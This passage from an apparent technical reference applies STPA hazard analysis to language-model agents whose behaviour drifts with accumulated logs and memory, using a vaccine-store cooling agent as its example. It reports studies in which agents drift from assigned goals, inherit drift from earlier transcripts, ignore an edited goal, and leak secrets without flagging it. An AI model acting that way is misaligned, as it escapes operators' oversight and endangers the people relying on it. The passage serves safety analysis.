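Clearing the log may have had no effect, because the interval for the difference between 9% and 6% runs from −2.2 to 8.2 points. If the true rates were 9% and 6%, the tester would need about 1,200 probes per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test also lacks a condition with the log kept and the memory cleared, so the log might have produced a rate of 9% without any notes. The results therefore don't establish that the notes caused five points of the rise and the log caused the other three.

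The effect of the full reset is also less certain than it looks. If the true rate of unsafe actions after the reset were 3%, three times the fresh agent's observed rate, the tester would still see two or fewer unsafe actions in about 6% of tests.

These intervals assume that the 200 probes are independent, which is false if they share a log. With a single run, the tester learns about that run's log but hardly anything about the next run's. Using 20 runs with 10 probes each is better, but the probes within a run will still be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, the 200 probes contain about as much information as 105 independent ones. The interval for the effect of the notes then widens to between 0.1 and 9.9 points, which only just excludes zero.

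Testers also tend to choose difficult probes, so a rate of 9% on probes does not mean that 9% of the agent's working hours are unsafe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues drew their main set from situations in which at least one system had failed in a pilot, and they warn against treating the resulting rates as the frequency of failures in use.

### A frozen network that improved with practice

Algorithm Distillation, introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), is the clearest early case of a frozen network whose behaviour rule changes. A reinforcement learning program improves its policy by trial and error, normally by adjusting its weights. Laskin and colleagues recorded the entire learning histories of such programs on many tasks, from beginner to expert, and trained a transformer to predict the next action at each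 point. Because the recorded policies kept improving, the transformer could predict well only by producing actions slightly better than the ones in its context.

After training, the network was tested on new tasks with its weights frozen. In one, called Dark Room, the player searches a 9 × 9 grid for an invisible goal, knowing only its own position and whether it has just earned a reward. The network started with an empty context, filled it with its own attempts and improved from one 20-step episode to the next. In a harder task, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. It came close to the best possible score, though fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements had appeared in training.

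Laskin and colleagues also varied the length of the context. The network first showed signs of learning when the context held about one episode, and it needed two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal policy. In a transplant test, they filled the context with the play of a half-trained program and compared the Algorithm Distillation network with one trained only on expert play, both with their weights frozen. The comparison network roughly kept up the standard of play in its context, while the Algorithm Distillation network improved on it until its own play was nearly optimal.

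The DeepMind researchers define an algorithm as a policy conditioned on a long history. Their algorithm is therefore the fixed function F, while the rule g changes and improves over the episodes. They trained their network to behave this way on small games, so the result shows what frozen weights can do, but not what a commercial language model will do. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes the method's dependence on long contexts as a bottleneck in complex environments. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, covers tasks that change partway through. It recommends that training histories keep the moments that reveal when old context has become invalid, such as the hour when someone shuts the vaccine store's door.

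### Beliefs and tool choices after talking and reading

Commercial language models' behaviour also shifts with context, even though nobody trained them on learning histories. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them talk or read, and then asked the question again. They recorded each model's stated belief and the action it chose in a task where each option implied a view.

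| Model and activity | Stated beliefs that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate with another model | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate with another model | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading political texts | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, reading political texts | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5, researching political topics online | 1.7% | 9.9% |

The debates covered moral dilemmas and safety questions. The researchers chose safety questions on which the two models initially disagreed, which left room for their positions to change. The reading material was up to 80,000 words long. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, the second model's stated beliefs shifted early, while its actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

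The last row of the table shows that, after its online research, GPT-5 gave almost the same opinions as before but made different choices in about a tenth of tasks. A hazard analyst who tested the vaccine store agent by asking it for the safe temperature range could therefore get the right answer at hour 400 and miss a change in the cooling the agent sets.

Some of the measured change in an agent's answers may be chance. An agent that takes one of two actions with a constant probability of 0.1 will act differently on two consecutive trials 18% of the time, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A tester should therefore ask each question twice with nothing in between and compare that rate of change with the rate after a long context.

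Geng and colleagues also tried to find which text caused the belief shifts. In three conservative works, they masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey topic, and Grok 4's beliefs still shifted in 90% of cases. They concluded that the broader framing of the reading mattered more than specific facts. For the vaccine store, deleting the one note that mentions the door might not undo the effect of a long log about a struggling refrigerator.

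### Goal drift and inherited goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a simulated investment firm. The agent's instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. The drift score compares the agent's investments with those of an agent under no pressure. If the unpressured agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit the goal and the pressured one puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.

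Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per condition. Scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plainly worded goal of maximising profit. A more forceful instruction substantially reduced drift in every model.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. All the models drifted more after longer periods of pursuing profit, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted drift best. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking, though it sometimes failed to sell wrong ones it already held. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. STPA treats a missing action as potentially unsafe, so probes for the vaccine store should include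 situations in which the agent has to change a setting that has worked for weeks.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking history with a single token repeated to the same total length. Drift fell sharply in almost every case, so length alone explained little. When they instead replaced the agent's own messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of earlier replies, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

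In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment experiment with newer models and 10 seeds per condition. Over 30 quarters of direct pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. The researchers then had each newer model continue for 10 more quarters from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted.

- Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally adopted the drift and took it further.
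- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the versions that reason before answering, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.
- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

After a longer transcript that included a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 always returned to the original goal. The direct-pressure version of the transplant used only one GPT-4o mini transcript, and different transcripts might have given a different ranking. Recovery also depended on the setting. Most of the models recovered fully from the weaker model's transcript when the task was to order patients in an emergency room, with insured patients first.

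In another of their experiments, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, to change the goal to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Similarly, if the vaccine coordinator lowered the store's target from 5 °C to 4 °C, an agent like the first two might keep following its log instead of the new target.

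These results are also a reason to test after a model swap, because a new model that passes every probe with a fresh context could still pick up bad behaviour from its predecessor's log.

### Longer runs and growing memories

Ding and colleagues' *ContextEcho* uses real work instead of simulations. Developers donated 57 long sessions with coding agents, the longest running to thousands of steps. The researchers saved states at points along these sessions and asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" A model in a fresh chat tends to answer that it has no preferences, while the same model after hours of coding may answer "Python". As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length.

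On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models differed from their filler control by at least 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 3. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. The 169 compactions in these sessions changed it by an average of only −0.03 points. In a September 2026 extension, the shift was large in Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points) and almost absent in GPT-6. The size of the shift depended heavily on which language model scored the answers, and for the 57 sessions even its direction depended on the scorer. Questions with factual answers showed almost no shift. The study therefore measures a change in manner more than in competence, and it does not imply that a model would cool a store differently.

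Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured unsafe actions in simulated office assistants that handled thousands of emails and requests for a medical practice and a university. Every 200 interactions, the researchers tested saved copies of the assistants on the same 40 deliberately difficult probes. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent acted unsafely with its memory, acted safely without it, and the unsafe content matched something in the memory. Violation rates reached about 30 to 50% in systems that searched their whole history, but often stayed between 10 and 20% in systems that kept only recent entries. Shuffling the earlier interactions left most of the increase in place, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order.

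Agents that work on a developer's computer were also tested, using 20 probes and up to 20,000 tokens of harmless stored notes. In all seven combinations of model and software platform, the agents exposed passwords and similar secrets more often as the amount of stored text grew. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, a difference of four probes. No agent flagged its own unsafe behaviour, so an analyst cannot rely on the agent to report the change.

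More experience can improve an agent's performance at first and later worsen it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that four models managing their own memories initially did better than they did without memory, but their performance then peaked and declined. One ended below its score without memory. Adding padding until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the content of the memories caused the decline. A tester who measured only at the peak would conclude that memory was safe, so the procedure should include tests at several amounts of experience.

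The tester should test the agent just before and just after each compaction, when its context is summarised. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) kept an agent's model, instructions and decoding fixed and changed only the context it could read. Success rates fell as the space for context shrank, even though the agent could look up the missing information again. According to *The Missing Boundary* (2026), shortening the context is not unsafe in itself, but leaving out the operator's constraints is. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) isolates cases where an agent completes its task but an earlier safety constraint no longer governs its actions. The tester should therefore score safety separately from success. For example, an agent that keeps the store at an average of 5 °C while swinging between 1 °C and 9 °C would pass a test that checked only the average.

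### Four explanations for the same rise

A rise from 1% to 9% could come from learning, imitation of earlier text, lost instructions or chance. Tests that clear the context cannot fully separate these causes, because clearing removes the evidence the agent learned from, the pattern it copied and the text that crowded out its instructions all at once.

Learning and imitation are hard to tell apart because a log is usually consistent with both. Suppose the agent has set the cooling to 95% ten times at readings near 6.4 °C, and the store returned to 5 °C each time. If it sets 95% again, it may have inferred that the cooling is weak, or it may be repeating the earlier setting. The tester can keep the ten settings and edit the readings that followed, so that each 95% setting appears to have cooled the store to 1 °C. An agent that learns from results should then reduce the cooling, while one that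 imitates should set 95% again. However, the agent may react to the strangeness of the edited log, since a competent controller would not have made the same mistake ten times.

To check whether an agent has lost its instructions, the tester can repeat the original instruction just before the probe. Ding and colleagues found that a reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all their models. But in tests on other output formats, a placebo with the same structure and no reminder of the model's identity worked just as well. So if the vaccine store agent improves after a reminder, that alone is weak evidence that it had lost the instruction, and the tester should check whether an irrelevant message of the same length has the same effect.

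Even careful studies have trouble ruling out chance. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks that the same agents had solved in all three trials without it. A language model traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a memory item that the agent had followed, and found no link to memory in the other 171. Three successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent solves a task reliably. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass three trials about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and will then fail one run in five even if memory has no effect.

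Pairing runs with and without memory doesn't rule out chance differences. If an agent acts unsafely 10% of the time with or without memory, and the runs are independent, then 9% of pairs will have an unsafe run with memory and a safe one without it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues guard against this by requiring the unsafe content to match the memory. A simpler check is to count the pairs in which only the run without memory is unsafe, because chance alone would produce about as many of those.

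### Measuring the context instead of the behaviour

Zhang and colleagues propose a measure that needs no probes. Their definition of context drift starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Let pₜ be the distribution of embeddings of the agent's context at step t, and p₀ the distribution at the start. Context drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

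```
δₜ = D_KL(pₜ ‖ p₀) = Σ pₜ(x) · ln( pₜ(x) / p₀(x) )
```

A simple calculation can replace the embeddings with two kinds of line, instructions and readings. For example, each might make up half of the context at the start, with instructions falling to 10% of the lines by hour 400.

```
δ = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37
```

Zhang and colleagues did not estimate this quantity in their experiments. Estimating it would take many runs, because one context gives only one embedding at each step.

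An agent's context can change without changing its behaviour. If the simple controller from the start of the example received the whole log, δ would still be 0.37, but the controller would act only on the latest reading and set the same cooling as before. A language model may also ignore 400 uneventful lines. However, it follows from information theory that, for the same probe and a fixed π, the divergence between the agent's actions at two times cannot exceed the divergence between its full contexts.

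Embeddings discard detail, so a low drift score between embeddings doesn't prove that the control law has stayed the same. For example, "The door is shut and 30% holds the temperature" and "The door is open and 60% holds the temperature" could have very similar embeddings but call for very different cooling.

As a practical substitute, Zhang and colleagues suggest context retention, the share of task-relevant items still in the context. The vaccine store agent might need four items: the target, the safe limits, the latest reading and a note about the door. If compaction drops the note, retention is 75%. They expect retention to track δ, but 300 extra lines of routine readings would raise δ and leave retention at 100%. However, a harness could easily check retention every hour, and a fall could prompt the tester to run the probes again.

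## Placing context and memory in the control structure

Once probes have traced a change in the vaccine store agent's behaviour to its log or notes, the analyst has to place that text in the STPA model. If the agent has saved the note "the compressor is weak", the analyst could put the note in the process model, as a belief that may be false, or treat it as a change to the control algorithm. The analyst could also draw a separate controller above the agent that adjusts the agent by saving, selecting and deleting text, and treat the note as one of that controller's control actions.

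Where the analyst places the note in the control structure determines what the analyst asks next. If the note is a belief, the analyst looks for feedback that would correct it. If it changes the algorithm, the analyst asks who approved the change and when the change is safe. If it is another controller's action, the analyst asks what information that controller had when it saved the note.

### How far the STPA definitions settle it

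According to Leveson and Thomas, a process model represents "the controller's internal beliefs used to make decisions", while the control algorithm "determines the control actions to provide". These beliefs can cover previous states, the controller's earlier actions, how the process responds, predictions and the state of other controllers. Almost everything in the agent's log falls into one of these categories, including the evidence that ten more points of effort barely cool the store.

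The definition of the control algorithm also covers the log, because the algorithm can use earlier inputs and outputs as well as beliefs. The two definitions therefore overlap on the material an agent accumulates.

The standard prompts for finding flaws also overlap. An agent that has drawn the wrong lesson from its log has an incorrect process model, but the same error also fits the "incorrect modification or adaptation" that Thomas (2024) lists under decision-making in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*.

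Thomas's procedure lets the analyst postpone deciding where to put the log. It first separates scenarios in which the controller received correct information and still acted unsafely from those in which the feedback did not reveal the true conditions. At 11:00 on the morning with the open door, the agent had no feedback that someone had shut it five minutes earlier. The missing feedback is a cause wherever the analyst puts the log, and a door sensor would address it. Where the log goes matters more when the reading is correct and the agent overcools the store anyway.

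For those cases, Thomas divides the controller into a control algorithm, a process model, and parts for interpreting feedback, for the controller's current mode and for its responsibilities, meaning the results it is supposed to achieve. Responsibilities can be fixed in the design, supplied by another controller during operation, or "developed and changed by the controller as needed". In the vaccine store, a target of 5 °C written into the harness would be fixed, and the coordinator's change to 4 °C would come from another controller. A target the agent took from its own notes would be one it had developed itself, so memory can change the agent's responsibilities as well as its process model.

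### How the method treats people who learn

STPA analysts already model controllers that change with experience, because many controllers are people. Leveson and Thomas call a person's process model a mental model, and they include "training, procedures, and past experience" among the influences on a person's decision-making. A technician who has worked with a weak refrigerator for a month may have come to believe that its cooling is weak and formed a habit of turning it up hard. The analyst can record the belief in the mental model and the habit in the decision-making, and still treat the technician as the same controller.

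*Engineering for Humans* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2016), a slide deck on automated parking by MIT and General Motors researchers, divides the mental model further into process states, process behaviours and the environment. In the vaccine store, the temperature is a state, the drop in temperature per ten points of effort is a behaviour, and a delivery due at noon is part of the environment. Under this division, most of what the agent learns from its log is a belief about process behaviour.

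However, Leveson and Thomas also warn that separating beliefs from decisions too sharply can hide important interactions. In their guide to finding causes, they therefore draw a person's choice of actions and updating of mental models as one component. They combine the two functions for software as well, but note that separating them may make the software easier to change and verify. A language model is software, but it resembles a person in this respect, because a single call reads the log, revises the estimate and chooses the cooling effort, with no boundaries in the code between these functions.

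In one such interaction, a controller assumes that its last command took effect. Engineers can rule this out in conventional software by inspecting it, but Leveson and Thomas consider it harder to prevent in people, and nobody can rule it out by reading a language model's weights. In the vaccine store, the harness writes "cooling set to 95%" in the log when it sends the command. If a valve has jammed at 50%, the agent sees a poor response to what looks like 95% cooling, and it may save the note about a weak compressor.

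The comparison with people fails when someone replaces the agent's experience overnight. Leveson and Thomas treat direct changes to a controller from outside as a separate source of hazards. Their example is aircraft software that the manufacturer can update over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. A developer who edits the agent's notes makes the same kind of change. Restarting a controller can also leave it with wrong information about its situation. The collision-avoidance system TCAS assumes that it starts on the ground, so rebooting it in the air may set initial values that are wrong for that stage of the flight. After a context reset, the vaccine store agent starts from its instructions and notes, without the last few hours of evidence.

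### A process model based only on training

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as the AI's understanding of the controlled process "based on pre-training, post-training, or further fine-tuning". All three change the model's weights, so the definition leaves out context and memory.

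Read literally, the definition means that the vaccine store agent has the same process model at 10:00 and 11:00, because it was not trained in between. The log would then have to count as feedback or as another input to the control algorithm, which Barrett and colleagues' definition of "control algorithm" allows. The analyst could still record the unsafe action, but would have no place to record the false belief behind it, that ten more points of effort cool the store by only 0.4 °C.

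This limitation applies more to one sentence than to their analysis, which concerns human controllers supervising a system that contains AI. They explicitly exclude automated AI controllers. Their framework therefore applies one level higher in the vaccine store, where the coordinator supervises the agent.

At that level, Barrett and colleagues list things about an AI system that its human controller may misunderstand, such as its capabilities, its past behaviour and its "dynamic change". Their examples of dynamic change are online learning and model updates. A growing log is neither, so the analyst should add it to the list. The coordinator may have watched the agent pass every test with an empty log and may still rely on those results at hour 400.

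Barrett and colleagues tried their prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency's AI agent monitors chats for bomb threats. They found the framework easy to apply and many of its general prompts relevant. Since they wrote both the prompts and the case, their result is weak evidence that other analysts would find the same causes.

### Managed and managing systems

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) develops the option of a separate controller in detail. A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs. It consists of a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which monitors and adjusts the managed system. In the paper's simplest example, a feedback controller keeps water hot, and a managing system above it changes the controller's gains, the numbers that set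 how strongly it reacts to errors.

Diemert and Weber assume that the managing system follows a common design called MAPE-K. A monitor collects data, an analyser decides whether a change is needed and identifies options, a planner chooses one and an executor applies it. All four share a store called Knowledge, which contains models of the managed system, its environment and the goals of adaptation, plus working models for tasks such as prediction. They treat Knowledge as a process model, so the prompts for false beliefs apply to it directly.

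Their method adds a step to STPA after the analyst has drawn the control structure. The analyst sorts each adaptation into one of four types, and the type determines what to look for when identifying unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. The types depend on what engineers can show about the change in advance, whereas Eslami and Yu's levels rank what an agent has the authority to change.

| Type | What the managing system does | What the analyst must consider | Example in a vaccine store |
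|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes changes that do not affect safety functions | Monitoring or adjustment that disturbs the managed system by accident | Rewording the weekly report |
| I | Picks from a list of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | An option from outside the list, a corrupted list, or an option applied wrongly | Switching between two cooling laws that are safe with the door open or shut |
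| II | Picks from a list of options that are safe only in stated conditions, after checking those conditions | Late, missing or wrong monitoring, and options applied in the wrong conditions | Using a strong cooling law only while a sensor shows that the door is open |
| III | Makes changes that engineers could not list or show to be safe in advance, so it must assess them during operation | Everything under Type II, plus a late or missing fail-safe response and outdated or conflicting goals | Writing a new cooling rule |

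Even Type 0 adaptations need some analysis. Diemert and Weber describe a monitoring component that sends a controller so many requests that the controller's critical tasks run short of processor time. They also criticise earlier hazard analyses of self-adaptive systems for assuming that the managing system carries out its adaptations faithfully.

The water heater is Type II, because its gains come from a fixed list but are safe only in certain conditions. In one unsafe control action, the monitor records a change in the incoming water flow late, so the managing system picks gains for the old flow and the water may overheat. Diemert and Weber found 8 unsafe control actions and 12 loss scenarios for the heater, and proposed 15 mitigations. They classified a wireless sensor network and an underwater robot as Type III and found 29 and 45 unsafe control actions, respectively. Those two systems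 are also much larger than the heater, so we cannot conclude from the higher counts that Type III adaptation caused the extra hazards.

The examples show that analysts can use the method, but Diemert and Weber did not test whether it finds more hazards than ordinary STPA or whether different analysts would reach the same results. They also caution that the method may not suit systems without the MAPE-K design, and a language model agent may have no separate monitor, analyser or planner.

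### When something outside the model selects the context

If the vaccine store's harness only appends each reading to the log, it makes no choices, so the control structure has no managing system. Diemert and Weber's method then has nothing to classify, even though the agent's cooling in response to 6.4 °C rose from 60% to 95%. In this design, the analyst should put the log in the process model and use the ordinary prompts for false beliefs.

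An agent has a managing system once something chooses what the model reads. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, Paul (2026) kept a model frozen and trained a separate policy to select its context. The policy chooses among 729 configurations of six settings, including prompt style, memory use and the number of steps allowed. In Diemert and Weber's terms, the policy is the managing system and the frozen model is part of the managed system.

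A list of 729 configurations isn't enough to make the adaptation Type I or Type II, because both types also require evidence that the options are safe. Paul measured rewards for completing tasks, not safety. A configuration also fixes only the form of the context. It may contain the instruction "include the five most relevant notes", but not the notes themselves. The analyst can classify the adaptation as Type II only if engineers have shown that each configuration is safe with any notes that might fill it, under conditions the harness can check. Otherwise, it is Type III.

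Rewards may also fall while a policy learns during operation. Paul defined a stable policy as one whose average reward does not fall as it gains experience, but in three of four test runs, rewards trended slightly downwards over 60 episodes. Paul attributes this to too little experience, since 60 episodes can cover at most 8% of the configurations. A vaccine store policy that tried a new configuration every hour would need a month to try them all.

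Paul's policy also had no useful measure of its own uncertainty. Its average confidence in the chosen configuration was 0.0014, about one in 729, while the agent succeeded in roughly 60% of episodes. If a Type III analysis used low confidence to trigger the fail-safe response, it would do so in almost every episode, and the coordinator could not tell which episodes mattered.

A smaller list does not remove the risk. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemCon, a separate controller that chooses when an agent retrieves, consolidates or forgets stored material. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent's model, MemCon raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 points over the memory system it managed. But its learning rule gives untried actions an infinite bonus, so in each situation it tries every action once before settling on the best. In the vaccine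 store, those trials could include skipping the memory or deleting notes during a warm delivery. The analyst should therefore draw such a controller as its own box and list deleting and withholding text among its control actions.

### When the agent writes its own notes

Jiang and colleagues contrast MemCon with MemGPT, an earlier system in which the language model manages its own memory. Many note-taking agents work similarly. If the vaccine store agent both sets the cooling and decides what to save, the part that manages memory is inside the agent whose memory it manages.

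The analyst can still draw one language model as two boxes, a cooling controller and a memory controller above it. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure is a functional model, not a physical one. With two boxes, the analyst can examine note-saving separately and consider notes that are missing, wrong, late or kept too long.

The cooling controller and the memory controller are not independent, because they share the same weights and usually the same context. If a jammed valve leads the agent to conclude that the compressor is weak, the cooling controller acts on that mistake and the memory controller saves it. Diemert and Weber's managing system can at least compare the managed system with a separate model of it, but when the agent reviews its own notes, the misleading log that produced them may still be in its context.

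Free-text notes tend towards Type III because nobody can list them in advance. A vocabulary of only a thousand words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any set engineers could test. Similarly, *Jev-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system in which the agent fills the store through its own interactions, and the system must reorganise the store over time rather than fix it in advance.

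A note can also change any part of the controller. "The compressor is weak" changes a belief, "always use high effort" changes how the agent chooses actions, and "aim for 4 °C" changes its goal. Because notes can change goals, the Type III prompt about outdated or conflicting goals matters here. Type III also requires that something assess each change during operation, and an ordinary note-taking agent may save a sentence without this assessment.

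Not every memory is Type III. Suppose the harness accepts only "open", "shut" or "unknown" as an entry for the door and checks the entry against a sensor. If engineers have shown that the agent cools the store safely whenever the entry is true or "unknown", that part of the memory is Type II. It is harder to show that a memory is Type 0, because even a note unrelated to cooling enters the same context as the readings, and Geng and colleagues' masking test suggests that text can shift a model's beliefs through its broad framing.

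### A working rule for sorting the text

The following rule is this reference's proposal, not part of STPA. Statements about the process go in the process model, and rules, goals and procedures go in the control algorithm. Whatever chooses, writes or deletes this text goes in the control structure as a separate controller, even if it is the same language model that uses it.

Under this rule, "the compressor is weak" goes in the process model because it can be true or false. "Always use high effort" goes in the control algorithm because it prescribes an action. The difference has practical consequences. Suppose the store is at 5 °C with the door shut, so 30% effort holds the temperature and each additional ten points of effort cools the store by 0.8 °C an hour. One agent has concluded from its note about the compressor that holding the temperature takes 60% effort. Another follows the note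 about high effort, which it interprets as 60%.

| Hour | Agent with the false belief | Agent with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets 60%, and the store falls to 2.6 °C | Sets 60%, and the store falls to 2.6 °C |
| 2 | Sees that 60% did not hold the temperature, and can reduce the effort | Sets 60% again, and the store falls to 0.2 °C |

Accurate feedback can correct the belief in the first note, but the rule in the second includes the word "always", so it applies whatever the reading. For the first note, the analyst should check that the agent receives feedback that could contradict the belief, and that it revises the note when this happens. For the second, the analyst should check whether the rule is safe in every condition where the agent might apply it.

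The working rule fails when a number serves as both a belief and a procedure. "Add ten points of cooling per degree" reads like a procedure, so under the rule it belongs in the control algorithm. Leveson and Thomas treat the gains of an ordinary feedback controller as beliefs about how the process behaves, and would look for tuning errors in the process model. Diemert and Weber treat the water heater's gains as settings that a managing system chooses. The earlier cooling calculation shows why all three placements are defensible, since the controller could store either an estimate of 0.5 or a multiplier of 2.

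Sources also disagree about where goals belong. Diemert and Weber store adaptation goals in Knowledge, which they treat as a process model, while Thomas gives responsibilities their own part of the controller. The working rule puts goals in the control algorithm because "aim for 4 °C" is neither true nor false. But an agent might save the same goal as "the coordinator now wants 4 °C", which is a statement about another controller and could be false. Sorting by grammar would put the same goal in different parts of the controller depending on how the agent worded it.

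A true log entry can also act as a procedure. "Reading 6.4 °C, cooling set to 95%" describes the past, so it belongs in the process model. Yet Arike and colleagues' results suggest that agents sometimes copy the pattern of their earlier replies, and an agent that did so here would use the entry as an instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests keeping facts and skills in separate stores, by analogy with human memory, but this does not solve the problem because the model can still read a fact as a cue to act.

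When a note's wording leaves its placement unclear, the analyst can adapt the earlier test that separates learning from imitation, by keeping the note fixed and supplying logs in which 60% cooling has clearly lowered the temperature. Regardless of its wording, the note is working as a belief if the agent reduces the cooling, and as a rule if the agent still sets 60%. A note that gives mixed results should go in both places, with both sets of prompts, though this repeats some work.

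## One hazard analysis carried out under both descriptions

We can apply all four steps of STPA to the vaccine store twice, once treating the agent as a fixed controller and once as a changing control law, to see whether an analyst would find the same dangers both times. Sorting notes one at a time does not show this.

The agent here behaves like the learning controller in the earlier cooling calculation. It chooses its effort by dividing the number of degrees the store is above 5 °C by its estimate of the cooling gain, and it revises that estimate after every reading. A language model is unlikely to follow this arithmetic exactly, but the arithmetic makes each step of the analysis easy to check.

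### Losses, hazards and system constraints

The first step gives the same result under both descriptions, because losses and hazards concern patients, vaccine and temperature, not how the agent chooses actions. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* suggests listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. Patients value protection, and the clinic values its stock and its ability to run vaccination sessions, which gives three losses.

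- L-1: Patients receive vaccine that does not protect them.
- L-2: The clinic's vaccine stock is worthless.
- L-3: The clinic has to cancel vaccination sessions.

The analyst then links each hazard to the losses it can cause and inverts it to get a constraint.

| Hazard | Losses | System constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The store is below 2 °C while it holds vaccine | L-1, L-2, L-3 | The store must stay at or above 2 °C whenever it holds vaccine |
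| H-2: The store is above 8 °C while it holds vaccine | L-1, L-2, L-3 | The store must stay at or below 8 °C whenever it holds vaccine |
| H-3: Vaccine that has been outside the range is still available for use | L-1 | If vaccine has been outside the range, staff must find out and set it aside before anyone uses it |

The list includes H-3 as well as H-2 because a spoiled vial may look normal, so patients could still receive it after the temperature has recovered. Leveson and Thomas recommend "if" constraints like the last one to limit the damage once a hazard has occurred.

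They also advise against naming a particular solution in a system constraint. A constraint such as "The store must have a door sensor" would go against that advice and favour the fixed description before the analysis had properly begun.

### Two control structures

The two analyses share most of the control structure, in which the vaccine coordinator controls the agent and the agent controls the refrigeration unit. The agent receives the hourly reading, and the coordinator receives the log and the daily lowest and highest temperatures. Staff open and close the door, which affects the store, but the agent receives no direct signal from the door. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process, as the agent is here.

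Under the fixed description, the agent is a single controller. Its control algorithm is "divide the excess temperature by the estimated gain", and its process model contains the temperature and the estimated gain. Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. In their example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to tell when the aircraft is skidding. The same reasoning for the vaccine store gives this table.

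| What the agent is responsible for | What it must know | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the store to 5 °C | The current temperature | The logger's reading |
| Choosing the right effort | The cooling gain | The change in the reading after each setting |
| Telling weak cooling from extra heat | Whether heat is entering the store | None |

The analyst therefore finds the missing feedback in the second step, before writing any unsafe control actions. The analyst still has to think of the third responsibility, but the second one leads to it, because the gain can be inferred from a change in the reading only if nothing else is heating the store.

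The changing description represents the agent as two boxes, although one language model does the work of both. The lower box is the current control law, which multiplies the excess temperature by a multiplier to get the effort. The upper box changes the multiplier, using past readings and efforts as feedback.

This diagram has no entry for heat from the door, but it shows that the upper box can raise the multiplier at any time, while the coordinator has no control action to lower or limit it and no feedback on its value. In the single-box diagram, the multiplier is just a belief inside the agent, so nobody would expect the coordinator to have authority over it.

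*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in a generic AI company's internal coding agents, which it modelled from public documents. The documents named a controller with authority to expand the agents' deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. Real companies may have a controller with authority to reduce deployment and not mention it in what they publish.

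### Unsafe control actions of each type

Leveson and Thomas build an unsafe control action from the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context and a link to the hazards. In the table below, each unit of extra cooling lowers the store's temperature by 0.5 °C per hour, and an open door raises it by 0.75 °C per hour. With neither, the temperature stays constant. The middle column describes the true state of the store, so it belongs to both analyses, while the right-hand column comes only from the changing description.

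| Type | Cooling effort | Change of multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent adds no cooling while the store is at 7.5 °C with the door open [H-2] | The agent keeps a multiplier of 1 after the true gain has fallen to 0.2, while the door stays open [H-2] |
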